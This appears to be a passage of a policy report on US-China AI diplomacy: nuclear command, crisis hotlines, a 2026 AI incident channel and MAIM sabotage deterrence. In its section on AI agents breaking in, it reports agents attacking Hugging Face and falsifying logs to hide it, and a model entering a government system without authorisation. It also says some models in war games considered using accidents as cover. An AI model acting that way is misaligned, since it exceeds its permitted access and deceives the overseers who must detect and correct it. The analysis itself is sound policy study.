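The two governments may also understand human control differently. An American official used to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons might expect people to exercise control at several levels. A Chinese official who shares the PLA's distrust of its own officers might mean mainly that the top leadership decides, and might welcome software that leaves fewer decisions to everyone below. The statement also does not forbid the United States to use AI to locate Chinese nuclear launchers. Beijing might consider such use a breach of the spirit of the agreement, while Washington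 might consider it unrelated.

If two rivals promise not to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, neither can check the other's compliance, because that would mean examining some of its most secret command systems. Both will probably keep the promise anyway, since few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise as easily as a peaceful one, so it is weak evidence of either side's intentions. A government would be most tempted to break it in a crisis, when it might want to make its nuclear threats more believable by automating them.

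David Sacks can praise the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons and reject a slowdown in AI development without contradicting himself. A state that secretly gave AI control of its nuclear weapons would endanger itself as well as its rival, whereas one that secretly kept training more powerful models might expect to win. The statement is therefore a weak precedent for limits on AI development, unless both governments come to believe that a state that secretly broke those limits would endanger itself too.

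## Accidents, hotlines and threats of sabotage in a crisis

A government whose embassy has just been bombed has to judge very quickly whether the bombing was deliberate, whereas inspectors can take months to investigate a suspicious data centre. China has had to make this kind of quick judgement twice after accidents involving the United States, and Pakistan once after an accident involving India.

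### Three accidents

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The American government said that the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement office nearby. The agency had used a faulty method to locate the office, and its databases still listed the embassy at an old address.

China's government rejected this explanation, and many Chinese concluded that the bombing was deliberate. They found it hard to believe that the world's most advanced military could make such a mistake. People who think highly of a rival's technology will generally find its accidents less believable.

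President Clinton apologised publicly. The two governments had agreed on a presidential hotline the year before, but President Jiang Zemin did not take Clinton's call until 14 May. Crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts and talks on arms control and human rights. It went no further, partly because it wanted American support for joining the World Trade Organization. The United States later paid $28 million for the bombed Chinese embassy and $4.5 million to the victims and their families.

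On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane, with 24 people aboard, made an emergency landing on the island without permission. China said the American plane had turned into its fighter, while American commanders blamed Chinese pilots for flying too close. Neither government seems to have thought the other had planned the collision, but each thought the other's policy had made it likely.

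The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited about 12 hours for a meeting with a Chinese official. China released the crew after 11 days, once the United States had sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. The letter did not accept blame for the collision, but Chinese officials could present it at home as an apology. The wording helped in this case because the two governments could interpret it differently.

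On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that crashed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the crash the next day, and India admitted responsibility on 11 March. Pakistani officials complained that India had not told them at once, although the two armies have a hotline. They questioned India's account and demanded a joint investigation, but they mostly treated the launch as evidence of carelessness.

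India first blamed a technical malfunction, then in August dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. A government may change its explanation because it has learned more, but a suspicious rival can take the change as proof that the first version was a lie.

The missile was over Pakistan for less than four minutes, so a call could hardly have arrived before it landed. The lack of casualties and the relative calm between the two countries probably did more than communication to limit the danger. The same missile might have caused a much stronger reaction during a crisis, since Soviet forces raised their alert in 1983 over an exercise they had expected. All three accidents ended without fighting, so they cannot show how often accidents lead to war.

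### Why some calls go unanswered

American officials generally see a hotline as a safety device. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later American governments wanted reliable contact with Beijing for the same reason. Some Chinese analysts think hotlines encourage risky conduct, and American officials have said that Chinese counterparts compared them to a seat belt that encourages a speeding driver. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast far more than Chinese ones patrol near America's, so a hotline could let the United States continue its patrols at less risk.

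This argument depends on how much a hotline would change American behaviour. If it halved the danger of each close encounter, both countries would be safer unless encounters at least doubled. Such an increase seems unlikely, because the United States resumed its surveillance flights about five weeks after the 2001 collision, even though it had no reliable way to reach Beijing in an emergency. However, fear of an accident may discourage some patrols, and China would lose that advantage if it made accidents easier to manage.

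In a 2016 article in the *Naval War College Review*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston surveyed Chinese writing on crisis management. He found that Chinese specialists had adopted much of the Western theory, including the advice to keep communicating and to limit one's aims. But under some Chinese military doctrine, commanders should seize the initiative early, which is hard to do while waiting for a rival to explain itself. A Chinese officer could therefore accept the principles of crisis management and still follow a war plan that conflicts with them.

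Poor organisation could also explain China's slow replies. Tyler Jost, in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), argues that leaders are more likely to miscalculate in a crisis when their institutions prevent officials from giving them good information. An official who does not know what happened and has no authority to discuss it has good reason not to answer the phone, whatever he thinks of hotlines.

China has also withheld contact in response to American actions. It suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and his ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Both decisions look more like protests than attempts to make American patrols riskier.

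Chinese officers do sometimes answer American calls when China fears an attack. In October 2020, American intelligence indicated that China feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng, who took the call, and told him that none was coming. Milley later defended the call before the Senate. It dealt directly with a mistaken belief about American intentions, though nobody has shown that it prevented a war.

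### When AI agents break in

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 took place during a safety exercise. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached records about individual patients.

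As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. If the same model had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese officials would have seen an American company's software exploring a government system without permission. They might have assumed the company was working with American intelligence.

Investigators often distinguish an accident from an attack by looking for signs of purpose, such as concealment. A faulty missile does not delete its flight record, but the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done. Suppose an analyst sees a 10% chance that an intrusion is an attack, and thinks an attacker would hide its activity 90% of the time. If she thinks a malfunctioning program would do so only 1% of the time, finding concealment raises her estimate to about 91%. If she instead puts that figure at 50%, because she knows that agents sometimes hide their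 activity without instructions, her estimate rises only to about 17%.

Knowing how agents behave would therefore prevent some false alarms, but it would also help real attackers, who could blame an operation on a runaway agent. Some language models in Payne's nuclear games considered using accidents this way.

A prompt warning could help the victim tell an accident from an attack. A government that warns a rival before the rival has noticed an intrusion gives up secrecy, which an attacker would seldom want to do. The same message is much weaker evidence after the victim has found the intrusion, because an attacker would then have good reason to claim an accident. But the company responsible may not find out in time to give an early warning. By OpenAI's own account, it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had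 disclosed it.

### An incident channel with two names

The Chinese and American governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control. That is consistent with Trump's claim but doesn't confirm that Xi opposed new limits.

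On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". Trump had renamed the technology because he disliked the word "artificial", and the White House said the two sides had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry was more careful, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

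The two names probably refer to the same technology. But nobody had built superintelligence in the researchers' sense when the governments agreed to discuss it. A Chinese official who did not know why Trump had changed the word might conclude that Washington was organising its policy around a race to build superintelligence. The name could also affect what each side reports, because an official who took "SI incident" literally might not report that an ordinary AI system had broken into a bank.

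A bigger problem was that the governments had not said which incidents counted. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would trigger a notification or what it would contain. VOA asked several specialists which incidents might qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposed a notification whenever an agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI cyberattack that accidentally shut down a hospital. If the Australian incident had happened in China, it would have required a warning under Triolo's rule but probably not under the focus Chan expected.

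Triolo added that both countries would first have to make companies report serious incidents to their own governments. Otherwise an official on the hotline might have no information to share, and his counterpart might mistake the silence for concealment.

Low thresholds for sending warnings also have disadvantages. If each side sent hundreds a year, officials might stop reading them carefully, and each warning could reveal a weakness in a company's security. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, proposes that the two sides hold joint or parallel exercises on AI failures, and discuss terminology and risk frameworks so that different concepts do not cause misunderstandings. The exercises would be especially useful for finding out whether both sides would warn each other about the same event.

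### From Washington to Shenzhen

Military talks continued alongside the AI dialogue. Global Times (2026) reports that officers from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and how to avoid miscalculation. Later that month, the two countries' navies and air forces reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the newspaper that better hotlines would help keep the region peaceful. Global Times is a state newspaper, so his remark at least suggests that Beijing did not want to present hotlines as dangerous that month, but it is weaker evidence that the PLA would answer one in a crisis.

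In a New York speech on relations with China on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He said they were also setting up a direct line to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human authority as subjects, so Bessent may have been describing the American agenda more than a shared one.

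Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the speech text released by the Treasury, reports that Bessent denied wanting to separate the two economies. Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. An American official could see the restrictions as part of the "de-risking" Bessent had described, while a Chinese official might well give the speech less weight because of them.

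Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of this commitment from the interview: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and no major operation should start without human involvement. The first would require a person to take part whenever a missile defence system chose a target. The third might allow machines to make every decision after a person had started the operation.

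The Shenzhen commitment goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its meaning is even less certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording does not specify military operations or how much control is enough.

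Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would develop "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In September he had wanted to leave AI as it was, and it is hard to tell whether he had changed his mind about the danger or only about what was politically useful.

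The dialogue's next round was due in November, but the governments had not announced a date as of November 17, according to EconoTimes. Public accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not make clear whether a separate round took place. They mention neither an agreed threshold for warnings nor staff to receive them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

An incident channel is meant to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argued that states can also use the threat of attack, deterring each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. This relies on states being willing to carry out the sabotage. They called this approach mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutually assured destruction.

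If a state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals have reason to stop the project, whether they fear that the state will dominate them or that it will lose control of the system. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model, and if those failed, they could attack power plants or data centres. A state that expected this would not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and presented it partly as a description of the existing situation, since large AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage.

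A simple calculation shows how this threat depends on beliefs about AI. Let q be the probability that a rival's project would give it decisive power, L the loss if that happened, s the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. On average, sabotage is worthwhile only if

qsL > C

With s = 0.5 and C = 10, a government that puts L at 100 would attack only if it were more than 20% sure that the project was a bid for dominance and would succeed. A government that expected to lose its independence might put L at 1,000 and attack when it was just over 2% sure. One that regards AI as an ordinary technology might put L at 15, and then it would not attack even if it were certain.

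The builder has to guess this threshold and will be tempted to rely on its own beliefs about AI. Officials who think AI is an ordinary technology may therefore keep building past the point where a frightened rival would act.

### Where a red line could go wrong

The threat works only if both governments agree on what would count as a bid for dominance. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposed red line is too unclear and may come too late. A state might not discover that a rival had crossed it until there was no time left to respond. He recommended clearer limits that apply earlier in development.

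Earlier limits would leave more time but would also catch more harmless projects. A limit on the size of data centres would be easy to check from satellite pictures, but a state might exceed it to serve ordinary customers. A limit on AI systems that carry out AI research would be closer to the concern. However, Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be visibly starting to speed up its own development, because coding agents do so much of the engineering. Such a gradual process gives a rival no obvious point at which to attack.

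Hendrycks and Khoja defended MAIM against its critics later that year, arguing that states can deter each other without perfect knowledge because large projects employ many people and are exposed to espionage, and because governments can discuss red lines in advance. This answers the objection about clarity better than the one about timing. Even if talks define a limit, spies may notice an algorithmic breakthrough too late, or officials may misinterpret it.

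The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether MAIM would be as stable as its authors hoped. Under nuclear deterrence, a country mainly threatens to punish an attack that has already happened and would be hard to mistake. Waiting is often safe because the country can still retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a country threatens to act before a rival has harmed anyone, based on a forecast of what the rival's computers will soon be able to do, and if it waits too long it may lose its chance to act.

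Secret sabotage makes a poor warning because the victim may not recognise it. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for months before outside experts identified it in 2010. According to the journalist David Sanger, its designers wanted Iranian engineers to blame faulty parts or their own incompetence. A government that mistook sabotage of a training run for an ordinary fault would learn nothing about its rival's red lines. Once governments know that others sabotage training runs, they may also suspect sabotage when a run fails on its own.

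An accident like those of 2026 would be particularly dangerous under MAIM. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese AI laboratory, Chinese officials could mistake this for the start of a campaign to disable the laboratory. They might retaliate against American data centres, which American officials would see as an unprovoked attack. An incident channel could help if the American company knew what had happened and Chinese officials believed the explanation. But a state's honest explanations would be harder to believe if it had practised secret sabotage.

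Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres away from cities to limit casualties. Explaining escalation in advance would reduce some of the danger. But a remote site may look to a rival like an attempt to hide a project, and a site that can survive an attack may look like preparation to ignore the threat. The threats would have to be accompanied by some verification, and the technical methods for it are not ready yet.

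### Preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND consider whether a state might use force to stop a rival from gaining an AI advantage. This question extends beyond MAIM, because a government could attack without having announced a red line. The answer depends largely on how large and sudden a shift in power its leaders expect, whether they think an attack would prevent it, and how much they expect to lose by attacking.

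Each of these judgements could be wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so rivals may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. They also argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. A secret cyberattack could make such errors worse, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing its systems were already compromised.

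Other judgements favour restraint. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent rival. A government that accepts this has less reason to fear losing its independence, which lowers L in the calculation. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If leaders believed that, they could try to copy a rival's advance instead of bombing the site that produced it.

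In the nuclear age, great powers have had reason to attack each other preventively far more often than they have done so. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the possibility in 1969, but neither country attacked. Israel did destroy Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid, which was meant to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons, led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret effort to build them.

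An attack on data centres might work even less well, because a state could keep copies of its models elsewhere and its researchers would still know how to build them. China and the United States also have nuclear weapons, and Iraq had none. Leaders who understood these facts would probably prefer theft, export controls or a faster programme of their own to bombing. But covert sabotage seems less risky than bombing, so governments may be tempted to use it on much weaker evidence. A mistaken judgement about AI is therefore more likely to lead to sabotage than to bombing.
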